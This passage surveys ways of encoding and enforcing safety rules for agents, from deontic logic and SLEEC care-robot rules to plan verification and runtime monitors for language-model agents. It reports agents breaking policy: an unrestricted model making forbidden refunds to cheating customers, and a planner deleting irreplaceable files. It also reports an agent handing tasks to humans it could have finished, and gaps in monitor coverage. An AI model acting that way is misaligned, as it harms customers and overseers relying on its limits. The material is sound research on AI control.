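Someone also has to maintain the rules as they accumulate. Veterans Affairs has thousands of rules and three or four people to manage them. Nobody there is responsible for checking whether a rule still matches current medical guidelines, and once a rule is in use, nothing links it to its rationale. Thomas and colleagues report that people find most faults in decision support by chance, often while treating a patient. They recommend giving each rule an owner and keeping its rationale and history with it.

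The objection is right that no list will be complete, but a developer can still decide what the agent does when it lacks information. As written, the generic rules treat missing information as evidence of safety. If the database has no entry for a new antibiotic's effect on the kidneys, the condition about aggravating the damage is not met, and the program does not flag the drug. A developer could instead require a doctor's approval for any drug without an entry. The agent would then no longer treat a drug as safe just because nobody had entered information about it, but it would interrupt people more often and would still miss an unknown effect of a familiar drug.

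## Expressing permissions, obligations and authorisation in logic

Requiring a doctor's approval for an unfamiliar drug is a different kind of rule from forbidding gentamicin with cisplatin. A language whose only form is "if this condition holds, forbid that action" can prohibit actions but cannot require them. An agent that did nothing would obey every such rule, even while a patient died of an untreated infection.

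Programmers can stretch rules of the form "if X, forbid Y" a little to cover approvals and duties. For example, "If no doctor has approved the drug, forbid it" holds the drug back until a doctor approves it. But this rule makes nobody responsible for asking the doctor, and it does not cover what to do if the doctor has not answered after an hour. "Forbid failing to give fluids" is worse, because a nurse who has not given the fluids yet may be about to. To write these rules properly, a developer needs terms for duties, permissions, approvals and times, with meanings exact enough for a program to reason with.

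### The logic of what ought to be

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with what ought to be. Its basic symbol is O, for obligation, and the other notions follow from it:

- p is obligatory: O(p)
- p is forbidden: O(not p)
- p is permitted: not O(not p)

*Deontic Logic* (Follesdal, 1971) describes how logicians modelled obligation and permission on necessity and possibility. A statement is necessary if it is true in every possible situation. It is obligatory if it is true in every ideal alternative to the present situation, meaning one in which nobody breaks a rule, and permitted if it is true in at least one such alternative. Standard deontic logic, the best-known system, also assumes that there is always at least one ideal alternative. A statement and its negation can therefore never both be obligatory, because both would have to be true in that alternative.

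Under these definitions, whatever is not forbidden is permitted. An agent that treats its rules as complete will therefore count as permitted every danger that their authors overlooked. Safety rules need other terms besides permission, and the terms come apart in ordinary cases:

| Case | Holds | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| A vitamin tablet would do a sore knee no harm and no good | safe | recommended |
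| The agent recommends cisplatin, but the consultant has not signed the order | recommended | authorised |
| A doctor who does not know about the warfarin signs a prescription for ibuprofen tablets | authorised | safe |
| A robot waits in a corridor; no rule forbids this and nobody has approved it | permitted | authorised |
| Two antibiotics would work equally well, and the doctor may choose the first | permitted | obligatory |
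| A trial protocol requires cisplatin, which can damage the kidneys | obligatory | safe |

"Safe" has more than one sense. *Safety Logics* (Bell and Huang, 1998) begins with a logic of absolute safety and extends it to normal safety. Crossing an empty street, for instance, is normally safe, although a car could come round the corner.

### From constraints to L-safe in OaSiS

Hammond and colleagues needed most of these terms for OaSiS, but they began more simply, writing the rules against harmful additions to a treatment in an extended form of Horn clauses. A Horn clause, the kind of statement that Prolog runs, has one conclusion and any number of conditions ("H if P1 and P2 and P3").

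The clauses served as integrity constraints, which are conditions that the contents of a database must always satisfy, such as "no seat on a flight has two passengers". In OaSiS, the database held the treatment decisions that the doctor and the program had negotiated, so a doctor's change, such as adding gentamicin, was an update to test against the constraints.

A constraint of this kind applies to one version of the decisions at a time, so it cannot capture the order of events. If it requires both fluids and cisplatin, a plan that gives the fluids a day too late still passes because it contains both. The clauses also could not express obligation, permission or authorisation, which come up often in cancer protocols.

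The second step was L-safe, a modal logic that Das and Fox had introduced in 1993. A modal logic adds operators that qualify a statement, as "necessarily" does in English. L-safe has six kinds:

| Operator | Meaning | Translates into first-order logic? |
|---|---|---|
| [RECO]a | Action a can be recommended | Yes |
| [SAFE]a | Action a is safe | Yes |
| [AUTH]a | Action a is authorised | Yes |
| [t1,t2]f | f is true, or somebody does f, from t1 to t2 | Yes |
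| [PREF](a,b) | Action a is preferred to action b | Not in general |
| [OBLG]f | f is obligatory | Not in general |

Like deontic logic, L-safe is interpreted using possible worlds, but in L-safe an action leads from the present world to another. Hammond and colleagues wanted this because a patient's condition can change often and treatment has to change with it. They thought classical logic had no proper account of such updates.

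First-order logic is the ordinary logic of "all" and "some", and programs for reasoning in it were already common. The translation moves an operator's information into the terms of a plain statement. For example, "[9:00, 11:00] fluids" might become "Holds(fluids, 9:00, 11:00)", which Prolog can handle. Hammond and colleagues had a procedure for translating any sentence whose only operators concerned time, safety, recommendation or authorisation. An ordinary logic program could therefore check whether a consultant had authorised the cisplatin and when the fluids ran. The duty to give the fluids, which the clauses also could not express, still needed a more powerful kind of reasoning.

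### A duty that begins when another is broken

Obligation causes trouble even on paper. Suppose that a hospital robot must not enter a certain ward at night. If it does go in, perhaps because its map is out of date, it must announce itself so that nobody trips over it in the dark. If it stays outside, it must keep quiet, because an announcement would wake people for nothing. One night it goes in. Writing e for "the robot enters" and a for "the robot announces itself", a programmer might record this as follows:

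1. O(not e)
2. O(if not e, then not a)
3. If e, then O(a)
4. e

Statement 1 means that the robot stays outside in every ideal alternative. Statement 2 means that it is silent in every ideal alternative where it stays outside. Since it stays outside in all of them, O(not a) holds. But statements 3 and 4 together imply O(a). Standard deontic logic does not allow both O(a) and O(not a), so four reasonable statements contradict each other. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, including that the robot is permitted to drive into the beds.

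This is Chisholm's paradox, which the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963 with an example about a man who ought to help his neighbours. The obvious repairs fail because each makes one statement follow from another. If statement 3 becomes O(if e, then a), the contradiction disappears, but the new statement already follows from statement 1. The robot stays outside in every ideal alternative, so any claim about what it does "if it enters" is trivially true there. "It ought to be that if the robot enters, it drives into the beds" follows just as well. If statement 2 becomes "if not e, then O(not a)", it follows from statement 4, because a conditional with a false condition counts as true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, in many systems the statements are either inconsistent or not independent of one another.

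The duty to announce one's entry is a contrary-to-duty obligation. Van der Torre and Tan describe such obligations as in force only if another obligation has been violated, so they apply in situations that are already less than ideal. Standard deontic logic separates ideal situations from all others but does not rank the others, and therefore cannot express that entering with an announcement is better than entering in silence.

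For a program, the simplest way out is to put the rules in order, as a default with an exception:

- Do not enter the ward.
- Do not announce yourself, unless you are in the ward, in which case announce yourself.

The program uses its sensors to determine whether the robot is in the ward, not the rules about where it ought to be. Once the robot has entered, the exception replaces the default rule of silence, and the robot has a duty to announce. The prohibition on entering still applies, so the program can also record that the robot broke it. Numbered priorities would have the same effect if the rule for robots in the ward outranked the rule about silence.

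The drawback of ordered exceptions is that the program no longer derives one duty from another. In standard deontic logic, a robot that has not yet moved can infer that it ought to stay out and therefore ought to be silent. With ordered exceptions, it derives its duties only from the facts, so a planner that needs to determine how the robot would behave on a night when it met every duty has to work that out separately.

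### SLEEC rules

SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules are a current notation built on defaults and exceptions. Beverley Townsend and colleagues introduced them in 2022 so that lawyers, ethicists, doctors and engineers could jointly write down how a robot should behave.

One set of such rules comes from De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*. It governs a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. Their lunch rule, slightly reworded, applies only at mealtime, from 12:30 to 13:00:

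- IF the patient is not ready to eat, THEN remind them about the meal,
- UNLESS they are asleep, IN WHICH CASE wake them gently WITHIN 5 minutes, OTHERWISE alert a nurse,
- UNLESS they are in REM sleep (the stage with the most vivid dreams), IN WHICH CASE let them sleep and inform a nurse,
- UNLESS their blood sugar may fall dangerously low, IN WHICH CASE alert a nurse.

The first line is the default. Each "unless" adds an exception, "within" sets a deadline, and "otherwise" gives a fallback obligation in case the robot misses the deadline. Here is the rule on two invented days, with normal blood sugar on both:

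| Time | Monday | Robot's duty | Tuesday | Robot's duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:30 | Asleep, not in REM | Wake the patient by 12:35 | Asleep, in REM | Let the patient sleep; inform a nurse |
| 12:33 | Wakes, not ready | Remind the patient about lunch | Still in REM | No change |
| 12:40 | Ready to eat | None from this rule | REM ends, still asleep | Wake the patient by 12:45 |
| 12:45 | Eating | None from this rule | Still asleep | Alert a nurse |

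Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, point out that "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" does not mean that she misses it when she is in Rome, since she might join remotely. They follow the philosopher W. V. O. Quine in reading "p unless q" as "if not q, then p". On this reading, "open the curtains unless the patient is undressed" does not forbid a robot from opening them when the patient is undressed, so whoever writes the rule has to add "in which case do not open them".

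A chain of exceptions is harder still. Troquard and colleagues nest them, so that each exception counts only if all the earlier ones hold too. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, instead let the outermost exception that holds take effect, whatever the inner ones are. If a patient is not ready to eat and may be heading for dangerously low blood sugar, the two readings of the lunch rule give different duties:

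| Patient | Nested exceptions | Outermost exception wins |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | Remind the patient about lunch | Alert a nurse |
| Asleep, not in REM | Wake the patient gently | Alert a nurse |
| Asleep, in REM | Alert a nurse | Alert a nurse |

The robot's software uses the nested reading, so the nurse hears at once about a patient in REM sleep but not about one who is awake with the same blood sugar. Nesting is sometimes intended. In the centre's exercise rule, the robot asks about physical problems only after trying encouragement. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would not interrupt a patient who is merely unmotivated, and they add that severe physical problems belong in the robot's main program. But someone who reads the lunch rule in plain English would probably expect its last line to cover every patient at risk.

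Troquard and colleagues translate the rules into classical logic, even though obligation was one of the operators in L-safe that could not be translated. They represent "the robot has an obligation to open the curtains" by one letter and "the robot has an obligation not to open them" by another, with no logical connection between the two. Any ordinary solver can handle the result, but it will not detect that the two duties clash unless the conflict is stated explicitly. De Sanctis and colleagues do this with extra conditions, for instance that the robot must never be obliged to open and close the same door at once.

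### When an obligation counts as broken

Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, define exactly when a robot has broken a SLEEC rule. They treat the robot's history as a sequence of moments, each with a time, the events that happen then and the values of whatever the robot can measure. Suppose that an obligation starts at time s:

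- The robot breaks "do e within t" at time s + t, if e has not happened by then.
- The robot breaks "do not do e within t" at the first moment between s and s + t when e happens.

The robot can therefore break a prohibition at once, but it breaks a duty to act only when the time for acting runs out. Suppose a rule required the robot to alert a nurse but set no deadline. A robot that had alerted nobody after a week might still do so the next day, so no record of its past would prove that it had broken the rule, and a monitor would never have grounds to intervene. In the language that Feng and colleagues define, an obligation without a stated time limit has a limit of zero, so the robot must act immediately.

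The deadline also determines when a fallback duty begins. On Tuesday, the robot's duty to alert a nurse starts at 12:45, even if its loudspeaker fails at 12:41 and the robot has no other way to wake anyone. A careful author would add an exception for a broken loudspeaker.

In these definitions, the program checks a rule's conditions, including its exceptions, only when the rule is triggered, so an exception that arises later has no effect. For example, under the rule "when the patient asks for open curtains, open them within 30 minutes, unless the patient is undressed", the robot must still open the curtains if the patient asks while dressed and undresses ten minutes later. Preventing this takes a second rule, triggered by the undressing, and the two rules will then conflict unless the second overrides the first.

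Exact deadlines let developers test a design before building it. Calinescu and colleagues describe a home-care robot that must call emergency support within four minutes if it finds somebody on the floor. In one proposed design, the robot finished its current task before calling. A checking program compared a model of this design with the rule and produced a sequence of events in which the robot kept fetching ingredients for a meal and made the call after five minutes.

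### Enforcing the rules on a robot

De Sanctis and colleagues built software that applies their rules while the robot works. It turns sensor readings into the conditions in the rules, such as "the patient is asleep", and finds the exception that applies. It then passes the resulting obligation to the robot as a task that overrides its existing plan.

The software applied the nine rules for the rehabilitation centre to 750 cases with randomly chosen conditions and picked the expected obligation in every one. The sensor readings and the robot's actions were simulated. To make the test demanding, the researchers ran the simulation on a small wheeled robot with little computing power and the rule software on a separate workstation. The obligation arrived an average of 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, and the slowest case took 104 milliseconds.

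The perfect score is good evidence that the software follows the written rules, but not that the rules are right, because De Sanctis and colleagues worked out the expected answers from the same nested reading that the software uses. For example, a test with an awake patient at risk of low blood sugar would pass if the robot reminded the patient about lunch. To assess the content of the rules, they relied on interviews with four academics who had published on SLEEC, which led to several changes, including a new rule for patients who complain of being tired.

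Evaluation should be fast enough for rule sets the size of the centre's, which has about two dozen clauses (defaults and exceptions). In a further 5,500 tests on artificial rule sets, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses and stayed below about 300 milliseconds up to around 300 clauses.

De Sanctis and colleagues also demonstrated the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot made by PAL Robotics. The prototype does not implement time limits yet, so it could not enforce the five-minute limit in the lunch rule and therefore could not trigger the fallback.

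### Rules that clash

The home-care robot has another rule, to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. The rule about falls also has an exception. If the person on the floor does not agree to a call, the robot must not call for four minutes. Suppose somebody falls and refuses a call, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. The alarm rule requires a call by minute three, but the fall rule forbids any call before minute four, so the robot cannot obey both.

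*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) calls this a situational conflict, because the two rules clash only in certain situations. In a vacuous conflict, a rule clashes with the others every time it applies. For example, one rule might require the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request while another forbids opening them for 40 minutes after any request.

People who write rules in separate meetings will not notice most such clashes, so Feng and colleagues use a satisfiability checker, a program that looks for any sequence of events that meets a list of conditions. To test a rule for a vacuous conflict, the checker looks for a sequence in which the rule applies and the robot obeys the whole set. If there is none, the rule can never apply without a violation. To test for redundancy, it looks for a sequence that breaks the rule but obeys all the others. If there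 is none, the rule adds nothing. Suppose one rule requires the robot to signal as soon as a dressed patient asks for open curtains, and another requires it to open them within 20 minutes of the signal. A third rule that requires open curtains within 30 minutes of the request is then redundant. If the second rule allowed 40 minutes, the third would no longer be redundant.

The same method can show that a rule set blocks something the robot ought to be able to do. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. Each rule looks reasonable, but together they make the robot leave within 25 minutes of the fall, when it should stay with the person for at least 30. The home-care robot had a more dangerous fault. Its exception for people who do not agree to a call also stopped it from calling for someone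 unconscious, who could not agree. Calinescu and colleagues fix this by limiting the exception to people who respond when spoken to, so the robot needs a way to detect a response.

Eight people from law, ethics, medicine, engineering and other fields wrote 233 rules across nine case studies, and Feng and colleagues report 62 problems in those rules. The program's explanations were hard to use at first because they listed every measurement at every moment. Kolyakov and colleagues cut them down to the measurements that appear in the clashing rules. All four people who tried both versions solved the problems faster with the new one, though it also had other improvements, such as automatic completion of rules.

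The checker can also raise a false alarm about a contrary-to-duty rule. If the hospital robot must never enter the ward, the rule "when you enter the ward, announce yourself" applies only in histories where the robot has already broken a rule. The checker therefore reports a vacuous conflict, as defined above, even though the rule was written for that case. The "otherwise" construct avoids this problem for duties to act, because a robot that carries out the fallback counts as having obeyed the rule. In the basic form of the language, a prohibition cannot have an "otherwise", so somebody has to recognise the warning as harmless and keep the rule.

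When a solver finds a conflict between rules, people still have to decide how to resolve it. For the fire, Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calls from four minutes to one. The robot can then always meet the two-minute limit, but it may still wait up to a minute in a burning home because somebody refused help with a fall. They also mention giving the smoke alarm priority, which would remove the wait. Other conflicts are harder. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a user who wants privacy and asks the system to stop monitoring vital signs while the measured risk is high. People then have to decide whether privacy or safety comes first.

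Rules can also be consistent with each other and still leave the agent with no acceptable way to obey them. In Boissier, Bonnet and Tessier's *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Rights and Duties of Autonomous Agents* (2012), Tufiş and Ganascia check each new obligation against the agent's plans. If every plan that would fulfil the obligation is forbidden or has a forbidden effect, they call the obligation strongly inconsistent with the rules in force. If at least one plan is acceptable, the agent can use it. Suppose the hospital robot must deliver a blood sample by midnight and must stay out of the ward. These duties are consistent, but if every route to the laboratory runs through the ward, the robot cannot fulfil both, and it can discover this only by examining its routes.

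## Checking a plan before any step is taken

The hospital robot can check its routes on a map before it moves. Any agent that plans can check its plan for harm in the same way, while it can still change the plan freely.

In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) showed how to build this search into an ordinary planning program. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. In their main example, a user asks a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

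A classical planner starts with a description of the present state, a goal, and a list of actions with their preconditions and effects. It adds actions to the plan until they achieve the goal. Weld and Etzioni considered giving the planner a utility function, which scores every state of the world, so that a lost file would count against a plan. But the planner would then have to find the best plan instead of any acceptable one, which in the worst case means examining every plan. They chose two simpler kinds of constraint, which can express less but take little computation to check.

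### Constraints that start from the present state

The stricter constraint is dont-disturb(C), where C is a condition that the agent must not make false. Call the initial state W0 and the state after step j of the plan Wj. A plan with n steps satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every step j from 1 to n and every instance of C:

- if C holds in W0, then C holds in Wj.

For the disk, C is "f is on the backup tape, or f is still a file". Replacing f with a particular file, such as paper.tex, gives an instance of C. If the planner has left the order of some steps open, every possible order must satisfy the constraint.

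The agent must not cause damage beyond what exists in the initial state, but it doesn't have to repair what was already there. Suppose the constraint is that other people cannot read a certain user's files. If others can already read one of the files when the agent starts, the agent may leave it that way, but it must not make any of the other files readable to them.

This choice also means that any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent, because the empty plan changes nothing and so satisfies them all. Ordinary constraints, which require a condition to be true throughout, can conflict. For example, one user might require that a file be readable and another that it be unreadable. No general procedure can always determine whether a set of such constraints is consistent. With dont-disturb, the same two users would both be preventing the agent from changing the file's permissions.

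Weld and Etzioni write this last case as a single constraint, dont-disturb(P and not P), which seems to be a slip. "P and not P" is never true in the initial state, so by their definition the constraint forbids nothing. Two separate constraints, one for P and one for not P, have the intended effect.

When dont-disturb rules out every way of reaching the goal, it takes priority over the user's order. For example, the agent should refuse to free space if it can do so only by deleting valuable files.

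### The violation test and four responses

Before the planner adds an action, it runs a violation test on each of the action's effects against each constraint. The test returns the condition under which the effect would break the constraint. If the constraint is "P or Q" and the effect is "not P", the test returns "not Q". It returns "false" if the effect can never break the constraint and "true" if it always does.

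Suppose the planner considers a command that deletes paper.tex. The effect is that paper.tex is no longer a file, so the test returns "paper.tex is not on the tape". The planner then has four possible responses:

- **Disavow:** If the effect was already true in the initial state, the planner can add the action. This would apply if paper.tex were a temporary file that the agent itself was going to create. Here the file existed at the start, so the planner can't use this response.
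- **Confront:** Some actions have a harmful effect only under certain conditions. For example, a command that empties a folder deletes paper.tex only if the file is in that folder, so the planner could first move it out. The command in this case deletes the file unconditionally, so this response fails too.
- **Evade:** The planner can make the returned condition false. It adds the subgoal of having paper.tex on the tape, which gives the plan "copy the file to tape, then delete it".
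- **Refuse:** The planner can leave the action out and look for another way to free space, such as deleting a file that is already on the tape.

The agent therefore has to back up the file or leave it alone.

Each test takes O(ec) time, meaning it grows at most in proportion to e times c, where e is the number of literals in the action's effects and c is the number in the constraint. A literal is a basic statement or its negation. The count for c assumes that the constraint is in a standard form, a series of "or" statements joined by "and". Deleting paper.tex has one effect and the constraint has two literals, so the test needs about two comparisons. Testing an action with five effects against a constraint with four literals needs about 20.

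The time the whole search takes is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves the planner fewer options, which can make the search faster. But the planner may also have to search much further for a safe plan, and if none exists, it may never stop.

### Cleaning up afterwards

Sometimes dont-disturb is too strict. To search old mail in compressed files, an agent has to uncompress them, which dont-disturb(compressed) would forbid. The weaker constraint restore(C) restricts only the final state. It requires that for every instance of C that holds in the initial state W0, either C holds in the final state Wn or the user's goal implies that C is false. The agent may uncompress the mail as long as it compresses it again, and it may leave a file uncompressed if the user asked for that.

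The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal without considering tidiness. It then runs the violation test on each step, adds clean-up goals, and drops any of those goals it cannot achieve. This can leave an avoidable mess, because the planner may have chosen an irreversible action in the first phase when a reversible one would have worked. Weld and Etzioni did not see this problem in the cases they tried, and they thought one reason was that most actions on computers and in kitchens are easy to reverse. Restore would be much less useful in medicine, where actions such as injections are hard to reverse.

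### When the assumptions fail

The method depends on the usual assumptions of classical planning. The disk example shows what can go wrong without each one:

| Assumption | What could happen to paper.tex without it |
|---|---|
| The agent has complete and correct knowledge of the initial state | The records list the file as backed up, but the tape holds last month's version |
| Actions have predictable effects | The tape is full, so the copying fails, and the agent deletes the file anyway |
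| Nothing else changes the world | The user adds a chapter after the copying and before the deletion |
| Each action's description lists all its effects | The agent deletes a folder that contains the file, but the description mentions only the folder |

Using the initial state as the reference point also causes problems when other people make changes. If the user creates a file after the agent has started, that file was on neither the tape nor the disk in the initial state. The condition was false for that file, so dont-disturb does not protect it.

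Weld and Etzioni ended with a list of open questions. They considered the most important to be how to drop the assumptions that the agent has complete information and that only the agent changes the world. They were also unsure whether these constraints were the right way to represent harm, and how an agent could make trade-offs without a lengthy calculation of utilities. The constraints also do not limit how much of a resource an agent uses up. An agent making an omelette has to break some eggs, but checking that it breaks as few as possible may mean examining every plan.

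Asimov's law also forbids harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni suggested extending the constraints to other people's actions, so that an agent would try to stop users from deleting their own files. They expected users to find this extremely annoying. An agent with incomplete information might also spend all its time looking for dangers instead of working.

### Agents that learn, and agents among people

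Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, studied how to check plans that agents change as they learn. A safe plan may become unsafe when the agent modifies it. In her approach, the agent rechecks after each change that properties such as "never delete a user's file" still hold, and repairs itself if one does not. It can also restrict its learning to changes that preserve these properties.

*Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2001) addresses agents that work in teams with people and whose actions have uncertain results. It uses a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability and value of each action's possible results. Solving the model gives a policy, which specifies what to do in every state instead of one fixed sequence of steps.

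Users can add constraints that forbid or require specific states or actions. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, a related paper by Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, defines a required state as one that the agent must eventually reach with probability 1 from any state. The probability of reaching a forbidden state must be 0.

Suppose that copying a file to tape fails 1% of the time, and that the user forbids the state "paper.tex is gone and there is no copy". If the agent copies the file and then deletes it without checking the tape, it reaches this state with probability 0.01. The constraint therefore excludes this policy, even if the agent calculates that the free space is worth the risk. The agent may use a policy of checking the tape and deleting the file only if the copy is there, because the probability of reaching the forbidden state is then 0.

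These constraints can also require the agent to get authorisation. If a user forbids the agent from acting on its own in a certain state, it must hand the decision to the user in that state.

Pynadath and Tambe proved that their algorithm enforces the constraints and reported results from a real deployment. Their approach uses probabilities instead of assuming that effects are predictable, and these can also cover what other people may do. But the probabilities have to be right. If the model gives copying no chance of failing, the unsafe policy passes the check. A standard Markov decision process also assumes that the agent knows the current state, so a wrong backup record is still dangerous. Users' constraints can now conflict too, because one user may require a state that another forbids.

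### Soteria: verifying a language model's plan

An agent built on a large language model usually acts by calling tools, such as a program that cancels an airline reservation. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, describe a system that makes such an agent write a plan and then verifies the plan before any tool runs:

1. **Writing the rules.** A language model turns a company's policy and its tool descriptions into logical formulas. It also writes a contract for each tool, which states what must be true before a call and what the tool guarantees afterwards. People then check the results against the policy, clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks.
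2. **Planning.** For each request, a language model writes a plan in the form of a flowchart. It can use ready-made sub-plans for standard procedures, such as cancellations and refunds.
3. **Verification.** Dafny, a program that constructs proofs about software, checks that every call meets its contract, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through the flowchart obeys the formulas. If a check fails, the planner receives the error and tries again, up to eight times.
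4. **Execution.** The language model carries out the plan, and a monitor checks each call before it takes effect.

One airline rule requires the agent to check, before cancelling a reservation, that the passenger has not flown any part of it. As a formula, this becomes "for every call that cancels a reservation, there is an earlier call that checked the same reservation for flown flights and found none". Suppose the planner writes a plan that looks up the reservation and cancels it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours. Dafny lists the calls on each path through the plan. The path that ends in a cancellation contains no check for flown flights, so Dafny rejects the plan.

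The formulas can also refer to where a value came from. For example, a formula can require that a refund amount come from looking up the reservation, so the language model cannot invent it.

A language model may depart from even a verified plan. If it tries to cancel too early, the monitor blocks the call, and the model receives the rest of the flowchart, starting with the check for flown flights. If no branch of the flowchart helps, the model has to decide what to do next on its own. When the planner runs out of retries, Soteria goes ahead with a partly verified plan, adds warnings about the unverified rules, and relies on the monitor to enforce those rules.

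Verifying whole paths is especially useful for obligations. For example, one rule requires an agent that has written a file to read it back later. A component that judges single actions without seeing the plan can block a bad write, but it cannot ensure that the agent will later read the file back.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks. The airline and retail tasks come from τ²-bench, in which a language model plays the customer, and the rest come from Toolathlon, a collection of long office and programming tasks. The baselines were an agent without a guardrail and three systems that check actions one at a time. NeMo Guardrails uses a language model as the judge, while AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts use explicit rules. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule, with the best baseline first and Soteria second:

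| Model | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114 tasks) | Toolathlon (43 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

Soteria's agents broke no rules in any of these tests, while every baseline broke rules in at least 7% of tasks. This difference was mostly due to the monitor. In the airline tests with GPT-5.4-mini, the agent committed 13 violations with an unverified plan, 10 after verification was added, 12 after sub-plans were added, and none once the monitor was running.

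The plan seems to help more with completing the task. In retail tasks that required a change to an order, Opus without a guardrail called the right tool only 57% of the time, and it often passed the customer to a human after collecting all the information it needed. With Soteria, it always called the right tool. Sub-plans also made verification much easier, with 65 of 68 plans passing within the retry limit, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

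The gains in success are less certain than they appear in the table, because each figure comes from one run. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and a limit of three retries. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. On Toolathlon, if violations don't count against the agent, Opus completed 30.2% of the tasks without a guardrail but only 18.6% with Soteria. Many of the violations there were failures to read a file before or after writing it, which some users might accept if the agent completed more tasks.

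### Agent-C: checking a call as the model writes it

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent-C. This system enforces rules about the order of actions while the language model is generating its next call, and it works without a plan.

A typical "before" rule states that before the agent looks up an order, it must have identified the customer by email, and the order must belong to that customer. An "after" rule might state that an agent that opens a file must close it later. Rules can also refer to stored data, such as how the customer paid. Agent-C applies them as follows:

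1. The language model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, such as an order number.
2. Agent-C looks up the data that the rules mention, such as who owns the order.
3. It adds the call to the history of earlier calls. Z3, a satisfiability checker, then determines whether any continuation of this history could satisfy every rule.
4. If one could, the tool runs. If not, Agent-C discards the call, returns to the point before the tool's name, and has the model write a different one.

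If the model keeps producing forbidden calls, Agent-C stops trying and records an error message for the model to read before its next attempt.

Because Z3 checks possible continuations, an agent may open a file and close it later. If the model tries to end the session with the file still open, the check fails and the session ends in an error state. Kamath and colleagues prove that every session that ends normally obeys the rules, but the proof does not cover sessions that end in error. A continuation also only has to be logically possible, so Agent-C may let an agent open a file that the agent later cannot close.

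Returning to an earlier point in the text requires the model's probabilities for each next word or word fragment, which companies usually do not provide for commercial models. With those models, Agent-C has the model generate a whole new call instead. Returning to an earlier point also works better. With the small open model Qwen3-8B, the agent completed 42.1% of retail tasks using this method and 36.5% without it.

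The main tests used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. For the open models, the baselines were an unrestricted agent, AgentSpec, and DynaGuard, which uses a language model as the judge. For the commercial models, Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C only with the unrestricted agent. These are the percentages of tasks completed without breaking the policy:

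| Model and setting | Unrestricted | DynaGuard | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 25.5 | 9.6 | 37.4 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 17.3 | 17.0 | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 76.5 | not tested | not tested | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42.0 | not tested | not tested | 43.5 |
| GPT-5, retail | 71.0 | not tested | not tested | 73.6 |
| GPT-5, airline | 38.0 | not tested | not tested | 42.8 |

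Agents with Agent-C followed the policy in every task. Without it, Sonnet 4.5 did so in 93% of retail tasks and 70% of airline tasks. Qwen3-32B completed slightly more airline tasks with AgentSpec than with Agent-C, but broke the policy in about a fifth of them.

The difference was larger when customers tried to cheat. Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 such tasks for each setting. In one, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Sonnet's instructions forbade this, but the unrestricted agent tried to make the refund anyway. Sonnet completed the harmful action in 29% of these retail tasks without Agent-C, and never with it.

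Agent-C still depends on one of the assumptions from 1994, that nothing else changes the data. If a warehouse ships an order just after Agent-C has confirmed that it is pending, the agent may cancel an order that is already on its way.

### When a language model wrote the rules

Soteria and Agent-C guarantee compliance with the formulas, which may not express the intended policy correctly. If a language model leaves out a condition when writing a formula, the system will enforce the incomplete rule exactly as written.

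Kamath and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C rules from the retail policy. On ordinary retail tasks with Qwen3-8B, these rules gave the same results as the human-written ones, with 100% compliance and 42.1% of tasks completed. Kamath and colleagues consider both versions correct, but in their printed example, Sonnet's rule for opening a customer's profile is weaker. The human-written rule requires that the agent has identified a customer and that the profile belongs to that customer. Sonnet's rule requires only that the agent has identified a customer, so Anna could give her own email address and then ask for Ben's profile. The ordinary tasks are unlikely to reveal this flaw, because honest customers ask about themselves. Kamath and colleagues did not test Sonnet's rules on the customers who cheat.

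Human review helps but can also miss errors. While auditing their results, He and colleagues corrected some formulas and added others, so the first review had not caught every error. As in the MetaAct experiments, the same rules both blocked and counted violations, so Soteria's count of zero would not include any violation that the rules failed to cover.

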